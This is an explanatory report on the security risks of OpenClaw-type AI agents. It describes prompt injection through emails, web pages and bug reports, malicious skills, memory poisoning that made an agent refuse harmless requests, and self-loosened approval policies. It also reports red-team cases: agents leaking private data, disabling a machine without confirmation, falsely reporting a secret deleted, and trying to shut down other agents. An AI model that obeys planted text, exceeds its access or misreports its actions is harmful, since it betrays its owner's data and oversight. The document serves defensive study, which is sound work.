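# Security risks of open-source AI agents with broad system access, and the industry warnings about them

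## What open-source agents are and what they can reach

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue and answer text. People install OpenClaw, the best-known open-source agent, on their own computers and send it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It then reads their files, runs commands and operates a web browser for them.

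That access has prompted several warnings. On 12 March 2026, the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance (AIIA) published a notice on OpenClaw's security risks, and a longer guide to deploying the software followed. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published its own advice in May in its *Case Study* (2026).

### From a message to an action

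If a user asks a plain chatbot to sort their email and book a meeting with a colleague next week, it can give advice on sorting or draft an invitation, and the user then does the work. An agent given the same request opens the inbox, moves the messages, checks the calendar and sends the invitation. TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* lists email triage and meeting scheduling among the tasks that employees hand over to OpenClaw. The distinction is not sharp, since many chatbots now search the web or connect to a mailbox. According to AIIA, an agent differs from a chatbot in that it has system-level rights on the computer and works in a loop, taking in the result of each action before choosing the next.

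AIIA's guide divides OpenClaw into four layers, and the request passes through all of them.

An incoming message arrives at the message entry layer, which covers chat apps, web pages, desktop clients and the command line. This layer handles the login for each channel and converts every message to a common format.

The message then goes to the Gateway, which checks that it comes from an approved sender, finds the conversation it belongs to and passes it to the agent. The Gateway also manages sessions and permissions. According to *The trust boundary*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, it holds the settings, the credentials and the connections to the chat apps as well.

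The agent layer then builds a prompt from the request, the recent conversation, stored notes and a list of available skills, and sends it to a language model. The model's first output usually names a tool and its inputs, for instance "list the unread mail". OpenClaw runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply to the user. From the second call on, the prompt contains the emails themselves, and most attacks on agents rely on the prompt including text that other people wrote.

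The tools layer carries out the agent's actions. AIIA lists its components as the connection to the model, browser access, terminal commands, scheduled jobs, file operations, permission management, and skills and plugins. The agent uses this layer to send the meeting invitation through the user's own account, so it looks to the colleague like any other invitation.

OpenClaw gives a similar example in its announcement of version 2.0. A user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him, and the agent searches the user's email for the receipt and replies. With a one-sentence instruction, the user has let the agent send information from a private mailbox to another person, and in the example as told, the user doesn't see the reply before the agent sends it.

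### The model, the skills and the memory

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. It typically uses an external one, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, though an owner with strong enough hardware can run a model locally. With an external model, OpenClaw sends the user's messages to the model's provider as context, and may also send any files or emails it can open. IMDA warns that this can happen without the user's explicit awareness. TechTarget lists full control of an organisation's data as an advantage of self-hosting in theory, but this holds only if the model also runs locally, because an external provider receives much of what the agent reads.

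A skill is an add-on holding instructions, and sometimes code, that teaches the agent a task. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a text file that explains in ordinary language how and when to use certain tools. A calendar skill might name the program that creates appointments and list the details it needs. OpenClaw places the name, description and location of each eligible skill in the prompt so that the model can find the full instructions when a task needs them. Some skills come with the software, owners write others, and many more come from ClawHub, a public registry of user-submitted skills. The same documentation tells owners to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before use. In OpenClaw's usage, a plugin is program code that runs inside the Gateway itself, whereas AIIA's glossary treats skills and plugins as one category of third-party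 extension.

OpenClaw's *Memory* describes persistent memory as plain text files on the user's disk. The agent keeps a daily log and reads the current and previous day's entries when a session starts. It can also keep a file of longer-term notes. The model retains nothing else between sessions. If the agent has noted that the user dislikes morning meetings, it can apply that next week without a reminder. A false or hostile note can affect later sessions in the same way.

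### What an ordinary installation can touch

The table describes an installation on a normal user account with default settings. Its sources are OpenClaw's *Security*, the project's description of its own trust model, and IMDA's case study.

| Resource | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Files | Anything the installing user's account can open, including the files in which OpenClaw keeps its own keys |
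| Shell (the command line) | Any command, on the host computer, without a request for approval |
| Browser | A real browser; wherever its profile is already logged in, the agent can act in that account |
| Messages and accounts | Every chat channel, mailbox or calendar that the owner has connected, for reading and for sending |
| Stored keys | Passwords and access tokens for chat apps and model providers, which sit on disk beside transcripts of past sessions |
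| Scheduled jobs | Tasks that go on running after the conversation that created them has ended |
| Other devices | Commands on a second computer, once the owner has paired it with the Gateway |

Some of these entries depend on the owner's choices. For example, the browser starts with a separate agent profile that has no logins until somebody signs in.

The overview page of OpenClaw's *Security* documentation calls the defaults conservative, while IMDA calls the configuration permissive. Both are right, because the defaults restrict who can give the agent orders but place very few limits on what it may do once an order gets through. On a regular installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and on most chat channels a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code and no further response until the owner approves.

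Open-source agents have broad access partly because desktop operating systems mostly attach permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs. A program therefore gets more or less the same access as the person who starts it. OpenClaw inherits the rights of the account that installed it, so if the owner can open the folder with the tax returns, the agent can too, without anyone separately granting it access.

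The other part is deliberate. The maintainers built OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and their documentation describes running commands without approval prompts as an intended convenience, not a flaw. People who share an agent therefore share everything it can reach, so the documentation advises a separate Gateway for each group of people who trust one another. Users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's working folder, as the maintainers recount in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), but looser restrictions could expose the project to security incidents.

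This kind of arrangement violates the standard security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs. The request above needs the mailbox and the calendar, but not the command line. The rule is easy to apply to a program with one job. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, which is useful because its owner can ask for things they haven't planned, and withholding any permission will make some later request fail. IMDA calls this an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks only that users make it deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

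The usual technical way to limit an agent's access is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks a process can reach. OpenClaw supports several kinds of sandbox but leaves them off by default. Commands inside the standard container have no network connection, so a tool that fetches mail from there will not work until the owner gives it network access.

### From a weekend project to a foundation

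Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By early January it was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark complaints, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Three days later Steinberger changed the name to OpenClaw because he thought Moltbot was awkward to say. Reports from that winter use the names Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw for essentially the same program.

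On 2 March 2026, the project's page on GitHub, the site where developers publish and share code, had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, and GitHub describes it as the fastest-growing project in the site's history. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither number measures how many installations are running. OpenClaw wrote in mid-2026 that "4.5 million new claws" appear every week, where a claw is one person's agent. In that announcement, OpenClaw did not explain how it got the figure or say how many of those agents were still in use a week later. Nobody has a full count, because the copies run on their owners' machines.

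In mid-February Steinberger joined OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that a foundation would house OpenClaw and that OpenAI would continue to support it. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with a paid staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while running a team inside OpenAI, so the project's neutrality depends a good deal on commitments that OpenAI could in principle revise.

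OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. By the project's count, it had 933 contributors and included over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly half of all the project had ever accepted. Much of the effort went into making installation easier. The new version detects a ChatGPT or Claude subscription already on the computer, and the user completes the setup by talking to the agent. This makes people with less technical skill more likely to run it. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. By autumn, newcomers hardly needed the command line, and sandboxing was still off by default.

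### What "open source" changes

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, modify, install and share or sell the code, so the name covers a family of programs. AIIA therefore uses the term "OpenClaw-type agents" to cover the official release, versions that companies have modified for their own purposes, and separately built agents of similar design. A finding about the official release may not hold for the others.

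The larger consequence is that the OpenClaw Foundation has little control over the copies people run. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, but when the foundation publishes a correction, each owner has to install it. The foundation also cannot switch off a badly configured copy, or even know that the copy exists. Hosted versions are a partial exception. AIIA reports that China's leading AI companies and cloud providers offer one-click installation and managed hosting, so a firm controls at least some of the machines.

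An open-source agent's message-passing code is public, but the model that chooses its actions is often a closed product on someone else's servers. Making code public also doesn't ensure that anyone has examined it. IMDA points out that OpenClaw began as a hobby project and had no extensive security testing before its release. In a post for OpenClaw, Steinberger argues that openness made the software safer quickly because outsiders could find faults and companies that depend on it could help fix them. The vulnerability records are relevant to this claim about the speed of improvement. He concedes in the same post that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default.

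### Who issues the warnings

Because no single vendor can reach every installation, much of the advice to owners has come from organisations outside the project, which have different powers. An industry alliance, such as AIIA, is a membership body of companies and research institutes that publishes shared guidance but usually cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. A self-regulatory association sets standards of conduct for firms in its sector and can hold its members to them. The National Internet Finance Association of China (NIFA) does this for internet finance. Firms in one sector exchange reports of threats through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). A government agency acts under public law and may be able to issue binding orders, although IMDA's case study on OpenClaw contains only recommendations.

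In China these categories overlap. The list of organisations that drafted AIIA's guide begins with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, and also includes Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei.

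## How broad access turns small faults into large ones

Much of the early research on OpenClaw is threat analysis. Researchers start from the agent's design, assume an attacker with certain abilities (for example, someone who can email the user but can't touch the computer), and work out what that attacker could get the agent to do. This can reveal possible attacks before they harm anyone, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

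Three of these analyses, all from spring 2026, cover the whole system. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the components it treats as trusted, describes three kinds of attacker, and stages five failures on OpenClaw itself. It presents the results as evidence of how prevalent the threats are, but one staged success per threat can't establish that. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reviews published research, comparing 19 studies in detail, but includes no attacks of its own. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) also surveys the literature and adds incidents that security companies had reported.

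According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), how serious a fault becomes depends on whether one person or several use the agent, whether outsiders can reach it through a chat channel, whether it has third-party skills, and whether its browser is logged in to any accounts.

### Excessive permissions

A permission is excessive if the current task doesn't need it, such as command-line access for an agent that is only booking a meeting. The extra permission makes no difference while everything works, but it determines how much damage follows when something else fails. An owner who leaves it in place assumes that the agent will use its access only for what they asked.

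Broad access can turn an agent's small mistake into a serious failure even without an attacker. In one of the case studies by Deng and colleagues, a user asked for a basic security check. The agent inspected the system, then changed the firewall and restarted services without confirmation, and the machine became inaccessible. Each step was defensible given the one before. An agent with read-only access might have reasoned just as badly, but it would have produced a bad report without disabling the machine.

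Instructions in the conversation are a poor substitute for restricting the agent's permissions. When a conversation gets long, the agent summarizes its history to fit the prompt. If the summary drops a condition such as "do not delete any emails", as Wang and colleagues warn it may, the agent still has permission to delete them.

Checking each action separately also has limits, because actions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Reading a file, compressing it and sending it to someone are all routine actions. But if the file is private and the recipient is a stranger, the agent has leaked it, even though each step might have passed its own check.

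The main control is least privilege. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting each permission to one task and giving it an expiry date, so that a token issued for reading files can't be used later for a different job. They also want the agent to ask again before sensitive actions, such as deleting files or transferring data. However, they describe consent fatigue, in which people who repeatedly see the same prompt begin to approve it out of habit. Prompting only for the few actions that are hard to undo may therefore protect users better than prompting for every action.

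### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or an email, and the agent follows them instead of treating them as information. Deng and colleagues demonstrated this with a web page that made the agent drop a user's ordinary request and print a string of the attacker's choosing. Printing a string is harmless, but the same attack can reach every tool the agent has.

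A language model can't reliably tell its owner's requests from instructions in a stranger's email, because its input carries no secure label recording who wrote what. The model first splits the whole input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same vector in the owner's request as in the stranger's email. The model then runs all the vectors through the same calculation to predict the next token.

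Developers can place markers around the untrusted part of the input and train the model to give instructions there less weight. Both measures reduce the risk, but an attacker can imitate the markers because they are also text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

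Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit on what any defence inside such a model can guarantee. Part of the proof concerns a detector that sees one vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

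where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are. It runs from 0, when the groups are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, the best possible detector still gets one vector in twenty wrong. The error disappears only at 1, and for single words the distance can't be 1, since instructions and emails share much of their vocabulary.

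The rest of the proof deals with disguised messages. An attacker can encode the same message in endlessly many ways, and training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee that the model will treat them all alike. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory depend on a text's meaning rather than its encoding.

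The proof assumes, but does not show, that trusted and untrusted vectors overlap deeper in the model, where they also reflect the surrounding text. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that a model will resist every attempt, so a model could still resist nearly all of them.

Security engineers have solved a similar problem before. In SQL injection, an attacker types commands in SQL, the language of database queries, into an ordinary web form, and the database runs them. Developers prevented this with parameterised queries, which set the command's structure before the user's input arrives, so the database can't read the input as a command. This works because SQL has a strict grammar. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary language has no such grammar, and that developers train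 models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem rather than to SQL injection in his December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A confused deputy is a program with high authority that somebody with less authority tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

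The control therefore has to be outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues describe the standard form, the reference monitor, which is an ordinary program that checks actions against fixed rules before they take effect. It has to check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. This is one of the designs to which the impossibility proof doesn't apply.

David C passes on a simple rule for such a monitor to enforce: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who emails the user can't send messages from the user's account, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is sound, but it limits what an agent can do on its own. The agent that texted the user's brother about an iPad receipt had to read a shop's email first. Under this rule, it could have found the receipt but would have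 needed the user's approval to send the text.

The monitor also needs a record of where each piece of text came from. If the user pastes a stranger's text into a message, the monitor will treat it as the user's own.

### Unvetted skills

People who install a skill assume it does what its description says, and the agent also relies on that description when it chooses a skill. Deng and colleagues staged an attack in which a malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate one. In Wang and colleagues' account of the case, the user asked an ordinary weather question, and a misleading description caused the agent to route it to the attacker's code.

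The same hostile text does more harm in a skill than on a web page. The agent loads the skill as guidance on how to do its work, so it gives the text more authority from the start, and any code in the skill can use whatever rights the agent passes on. A skill with no code can still direct the agent to misuse tools it already has, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code will miss it. Security companies have found malicious skills on ClawHub.

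The safeguard is to vet a skill before installing it. Deng and colleagues describe analyzing the code automatically, comparing what the skill declares with what it does, and using cryptographic signatures. A signature identifies the publisher and reveals later tampering, but a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful skill.

A single review of a skill is probably not enough. A skill combines plain-language instructions, commands and components from elsewhere, and a change to any of these can alter its behaviour. An update can therefore make a harmless skill harmful after it has passed inspection. Owners need to repeat the check after updates, and to limit what even an approved skill can reach.

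### Dependencies, installers and model providers

Even a skill written in good faith usually relies on packages that other people wrote. Many projects don't pin these dependencies to an exact version, so two people who install the same skill a month apart may get different code. An attacker who gains control of a package, or publishes one under a name that the installer looks for, can compromise the later installation without changing the skill.

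The technique is older than AI agents. Wang and colleagues cite the security researcher Alex Birsan, who in 2021 described how someone could register public packages under names that companies such as PayPal used internally. The companies' systems then fetched the public packages instead of their own.

Some installers download a further script while they run. A reviewer who has read the installer hasn't necessarily read that script, and whoever controls the server can replace it later. The owner assumes that the code arriving today is the code somebody checked earlier. To reduce the risk, the owner can pin exact versions, verify the origin and integrity of each component, and stop the installation if anything doesn't match. However, a pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until somebody changes the version.

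The model provider is also a supplier, but the threat analyses barely cover it. Deng and colleagues trust the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the systems that run the model, so a hostile or compromised provider is outside their scope. The surveys by Xu and Chen and by Wang and colleagues have no separate category for the provider.

An owner who uses an external model trusts the provider to handle private material properly and to keep serving a model that behaves like the one the owner tried. The provider can replace the model without changing anything on the owner's computer. Owners can keep secrets out of the prompt or run a model locally, although running one locally means trusting whoever trained and distributed it. Fixed rules outside the model help against a bad substitution because they apply whichever model proposes the action, but they don't protect data the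 provider has already received.

### How one fault leads to another

A planted instruction normally stops working when the session ends if the agent has no persistent memory. But an agent that has it may save a note based on the hostile text and load it again in the next session. By then the note looks like the owner's preference or something the agent learned earlier, and the original email may be gone. Deng and colleagues planted a false policy rule in OpenClaw's memory this way, and in later sessions the agent refused harmless requests because of it.

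Wang and colleagues describe a slower version, in which the note goes unused until a search for related material brings it into a later task. An owner who notices something odd at that point has little reason to connect it with an old web page.

The assumption here is that the agent's notes are reliable because the agent wrote them. To counter this, Deng and colleagues propose checking new entries before the agent saves them and keeping snapshots so that the owner can restore an earlier state. Other proposals let old notes expire or separate the notes of different sessions, but as Xu and Chen observe, this also removes long-term context that makes an assistant useful. OpenClaw keeps its notes as plain text, so an owner who checks them can correct errors.

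Scheduled jobs can repeat the damage. Xu and Chen describe a scenario in which an agent reads hostile instructions in a file in its working folder and takes them as guidance. It then uses a tool in a way the attacker influenced and writes the result to another file. A scheduled job later reads that file and does the same again, with nobody watching. They call the scenario plausible but did not run it.

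The scenario is most useful for showing the weaknesses in each control. A list of permitted tools doesn't show that the agent is using them for the user's purpose. A limit on how often a job runs will slow a compromised job but won't detect that it is compromised.

An agent may also be able to loosen its own restrictions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines a group of flaws that the maintainers have since fixed. One let anyone authorized to run commands through OpenClaw also change the approval policy for those commands. Two others concerned which network addresses the software would accept from an agent.

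The assumption behind each flaw was "locally reasonable in a benign deployment", but together the three flaws opened a path from a model's output to code running on the host computer. Because a reference monitor must resist tampering, the remedy is to keep the rules somewhere the agent can't write to, for instance under a different user account.

Connecting several agents gives faults more ways to spread. If one agent accepts a false message, it may pass a summary to another agent that trusts it. Wang and colleagues recount an experiment in which agents followed a governance document that an outsider could edit. After the edit, one agent tried to shut down other agents, removed users and passed on the altered policy. Agents therefore need a way to verify who sent a message and whether it still applies.

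Adding agents can also raise the risk even if they don't mislead each other. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) put the probability of compromise at 0.24 with one agent and 0.86 with seven, in a system that carries out an action if any one agent proposes it. The second figure is almost exactly the 0.85 expected if seven agents each fail independently with probability 0.24. Requiring a majority to agree would help, but agents that run on the same model may well fail on the same text.

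### One secret, from file to screen

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), of York University in Toronto, describe how an agent could leak a secret without an attacker or a bug. Working from an anonymised report by a Reddit user, they reconstructed how the secret could get from a configuration file on the user's computer into the agent's reply. Such files often hold passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. The researchers used dummy values and offer the case as an illustration, not as a test of how often such leaks happen.

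The paper covers the controls separately, in a later part. The table combines the two to show where along the path each control would work.

| Step | What happens | What would stop it here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks OpenClaw to inspect or debug a local project | Nothing needs to stop, as the request is legitimate; the owner can limit the agent to the files this task requires |
| 2 | The agent searches likely configuration files and inspects the environment settings | Least privilege, or a sandbox that doesn't contain those files |
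| 3 | The agent reads a file that holds a key or password | Credential management that keeps real secrets out of files the agent can read; a request for approval before it opens a sensitive file |
| 4 | The secret becomes part of the text that the model processes | A filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it |
| 5 | The secret appears in the agent's reply | A check on the reply before anybody sees it |

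Early controls are more useful than late ones. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the secret has left the computer by step 4, and a check at step 5 would hide this from the user without undoing it. Restricting the agent's network connections wouldn't help, because the agent can't work without its connection to the provider. Logs don't interrupt any step, but the owner can use them to see that a key needs replacing.

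The harm from the last step depends on who can see the reply. There may be none if it appears only on the owner's screen, but a reply in a group chat gives everyone in the group the key. If the agent is also reading untrusted web pages, as in the Reddit report, an attacker could try to trigger the same sequence deliberately and send the result elsewhere. The controls at steps 2 and 3 work whether the sequence is accidental or deliberate, because they don't depend on why the agent looked for the file.

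### Three ways of dividing up the problem

The three broad analyses sort these mechanisms differently. Deng and colleagues sort them by stage of the agent's operation, from starting up to carrying out an action. Xu and Chen follow an attack as it spreads from the text the model reads to the agent's tools, its stored state and finally other systems. Wang and colleagues sort the mechanisms by the part of the agent an attacker targets: its reasoning, its ability to act, or its dealings with people and other programs.

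| Mechanism | Deng and colleagues: five stages | Xu and Chen: four layers | Wang and colleagues: three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Initialisation and execution | Tool and action | Interaction |
| Indirect prompt injection | Input | Context and instruction | Cognition |
| Unvetted skills and their dependencies | Initialisation | Ecosystem and automation | Execution |
| Poisoned memory | Inference | State and persistence | Cognition |
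| Model provider | Out of scope | No category | No category |

The division into stages is the most practical for people building defences because it shows where each control belongs. Deng and colleagues match 15 threats with five layers of defence. They argue for overlapping layers, so that a single failure does not leave the system exposed, but in their table ten of the 15 threats, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, have only one layer against them. The table describes what each layer is meant to do and gives no test results.

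Xu and Chen's scheme is better at showing how a small fault grows. It also shows that the evidence is thinnest for the faults that last longest and spread furthest. Of their 19 studies, 13 fall mainly under the text the model reads or the tools it uses, while stored state and the wider ecosystem have two each.

Wang and colleagues have the fullest list of the three, and the only one with a separate heading for the user's habits, such as approving prompts without reading them. However, they split up things that belong together in practice by putting a hostile instruction inside a skill under the cognition layer and hostile code in the same skill under the execution layer.

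The three broadly agree, but they shouldn't count as independent confirmations, because Wang and colleagues take both the weather skill and the false memory rule from Deng and colleagues, and the surveys draw on many of the same earlier studies.

### Are the risks new?

*Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, argues that OpenClaw amplifies risks all AI agents share but adds no new category. It uses Trend Micro's own framework to compare OpenClaw with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's hosted assistant, and rates the two about equal on most capabilities. Both plan their own steps and need wide access to the user's accounts, and an attacker's text can steer either.

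Most of the differences found between ChatGPT Agent and OpenClaw concern limits on what the agent can do. ChatGPT Agent typically asked for confirmation before sending an email and blocked bank transfers. OpenClaw did not enforce an approval step, and owners could allow it to make payments.

Trend Micro sells tools for monitoring AI agents and promotes them at the end of the article. It benefits more from a danger common to all agents than from a fault in one program, which the program's maintainers could fix. This commercial interest is a reason to check the article's argument, but not to dismiss it.

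Memory is the hardest case for this claim. OpenAI says ChatGPT Agent, the product used for comparison, usually worked within a single session, so it has no close equivalent to a planted note that affects later sessions. But OpenClaw wasn't the first agent with lasting memory, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of memory poisoning in other agents. The claim therefore holds for agents in general, though less clearly for these two products.

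Sources disagree on whether agents bring new kinds of risk compared with ordinary software. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection an old class of vulnerability. They group it with SQL injection and buffer overflows (in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls a program). In each case, data and commands share one channel. David C calls prompt injection a new class and considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it may lead developers to expect a similar fix.

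David C and Narisetty and colleagues disagree less than the labels "old" and "new" suggest. David C accepts that confusing data with instructions is a recurring problem, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that the earlier remedy doesn't carry over. Prompt injection has an old cause but needs a new remedy. The remedy matters more to somebody deciding how to protect an agent, and both sources recommend fixed rules outside the model.

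Akhond and colleagues take a middle view. They mapped the user reports and code issues they collected to existing categories of software weakness (CWEs), but conclude that these are "not merely ordinary software bugs", because a fault in what an agent reads can affect what it does. They say exposed secrets, open network ports and missing logs have established remedies. Access control and injection are harder, since the model's choice of tool determines how the agent uses its permissions.

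Trend Micro's argument is therefore mostly right about where the risks come from, but its word "amplifies" can understate them. A planted sentence that makes a plain chatbot give a wrong answer can make an agent send an email or delete a folder. The company says the fundamental risks would remain even if OpenClaw were flawlessly configured and every known vulnerability were fixed, although attackers would find them harder to exploit.

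Prompt injection may take a long time to contain, even though its cause is familiar. Pant and colleagues compare it with buffer overflows, which took engineers roughly three decades to contain. No single measure was enough, so engineers had to change processors, operating systems and programming languages.

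## What controlled tests found

In a controlled test, researchers set up an agent with dummy accounts and invented secrets, then attack it. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates for OpenClaw and similar agents range from 0% to 100%, depending heavily on the attacks, models and settings the researchers chose.

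### IBM's penetration tests

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system, that IBM Research carried out in 2025. Both covered proprietary agents, not OpenClaw. One system was an assistant that proposed fixes for bugs reported on GitHub, and the other was a platform for building agents. The testers got both systems to run code of their choosing on the host servers, where the containers meant to confine that code were poorly isolated. The paper gives no success rates because penetration tests are meant to find a way in, not to measure how often it works.

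The GitHub assistant's developers had taken precautions. They treated a repository owner's decision to give the agent a bug report as consent to everything it then did, but an attacker could hide instructions in the report that the agent would process and the owner wouldn't see on screen. They allowed only certain commands, but some of those could start other commands. Their existing monitoring raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service.

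Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code and design as of February 2026 and confirmed that it typically has its user's privileges and leaves its main session unsandboxed by default. The agent can also access its own program files and settings, so hostile text could in theory make it switch off its own protections. The researchers did not report carrying out such an attack, but they describe the risk as an intrinsic result of letting an agent act as the user, which means fixing individual bugs won't remove it.

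The paper's main lesson is to treat any code that an agent runs as untrusted, which means running it in a sandbox with few privileges and restricted network access. The paper also recommends permissions that depend on the task and the data involved, checks on what enters and leaves the agent, and logs detailed enough to explain a failure. OpenClaw already has detailed lists of permitted users and tools, but its rules apply at so many levels that owners can easily misconfigure them. The paper therefore recommends that researchers supply ready-made sandboxes for developers who aren't security experts.

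### Tests on OpenClaw itself

Wang, Xu and colleagues published an early benchmark in *From Assistant to Double Agent* (February 2026). They connected OpenClaw to Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, and planted instructions in the results that tools returned to the agent. An attack succeeded if the agent then called the skill the attacker wanted, from a set of 131 high-risk skills in OpenClaw's public registry. The most effective type of attack worked in 52.7% to 66.8% of trials, depending on the model. In separate tests with 40 cases per task, attackers altered an entry in long-term memory 60.4% to 71.5% of the time.

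All three models were already old in early 2026. The setup description gives the number of trials per configuration only as "N" and doesn't specify an OpenClaw version, so the study is more useful for comparing defences than for estimating how vulnerable a current installation is.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested OpenClaw in conditions closer to ordinary use. They ran it on a Mac Mini with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, though Stripe was in test mode and every account belonged to the researchers. They tested four models on 88 cases each and averaged the results over five runs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking first. The researchers checked the outcome externally, for example by confirming that an email had arrived.

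The agent took the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average when nothing was poisoned. The rate rose to 74.4% when the researchers planted false entries in its memory, to 68.3% when they added malicious skills, and to 64.3% when they changed the files that describe the agent and its owner.

These rates apply to a well-placed attacker. The poisoned text reached the agent through Telegram, the channel its owner would use, and the malicious skill was already installed when the skill tests began. An attacker who can only email the owner has a harder task.

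*OpenClaw in the Wild* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a threat analysis of how untrusted content crosses five boundaries, from chat channels to third-party extensions. It contains no test and gives no success rates.

### Two weeks with twenty researchers

Benchmarks mostly use prepared attacks, whereas human attackers adapt to the agent's replies. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, with an email account, unrestricted use of the command line and access to a private Discord chat server.

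The paper describes eleven failures. In one, an agent refused a stranger's direct request for the Social Security number in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Another agent gave a list of 124 email records to someone who wasn't its owner. The same agent also agreed to delete a message containing a secret for another person who wasn't its owner. It had no tool for deleting the message, so it erased its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, though the message was still in the online mailbox.

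Several other attempts failed. For instance, the agents refused to help forge an email and resisted one attempt at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often agents fail, because a single case is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. Their study is strongest on ordinary social pressure, such as urgency, persistence and misplaced guilt, which a benchmark of planted instructions can miss. However, their agents had more freedom than a cautious owner would allow, and some had administrator rights.

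### How much depends on the model

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated the model's effect from that of the surrounding software. They ran 406 tasks on each of three platforms with each of five models, for a total of 6,090 runs. The platforms were OpenClaw 2026.3.12; Nvidia's NemoClaw, which separates the Gateway from the process that runs tools; and SeClaw, a derivative with more defences and fewer functions.

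To test for leaks, the researchers planted fake credentials with unique markers and used a program to search nine output channels for them. Other tasks tested whether a planted instruction survived a restart and changed the agent's later behaviour, or whether the agent followed instructions in a document that conflicted with its user's request. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

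| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

An owner running GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw could have cut the rate from 69.7% to 21.9% by switching to either Claude Opus 4.6 or SeClaw. Doing both would have lowered it only slightly further, to 20.9%. For the two Gemini models, SeClaw made little difference overall.

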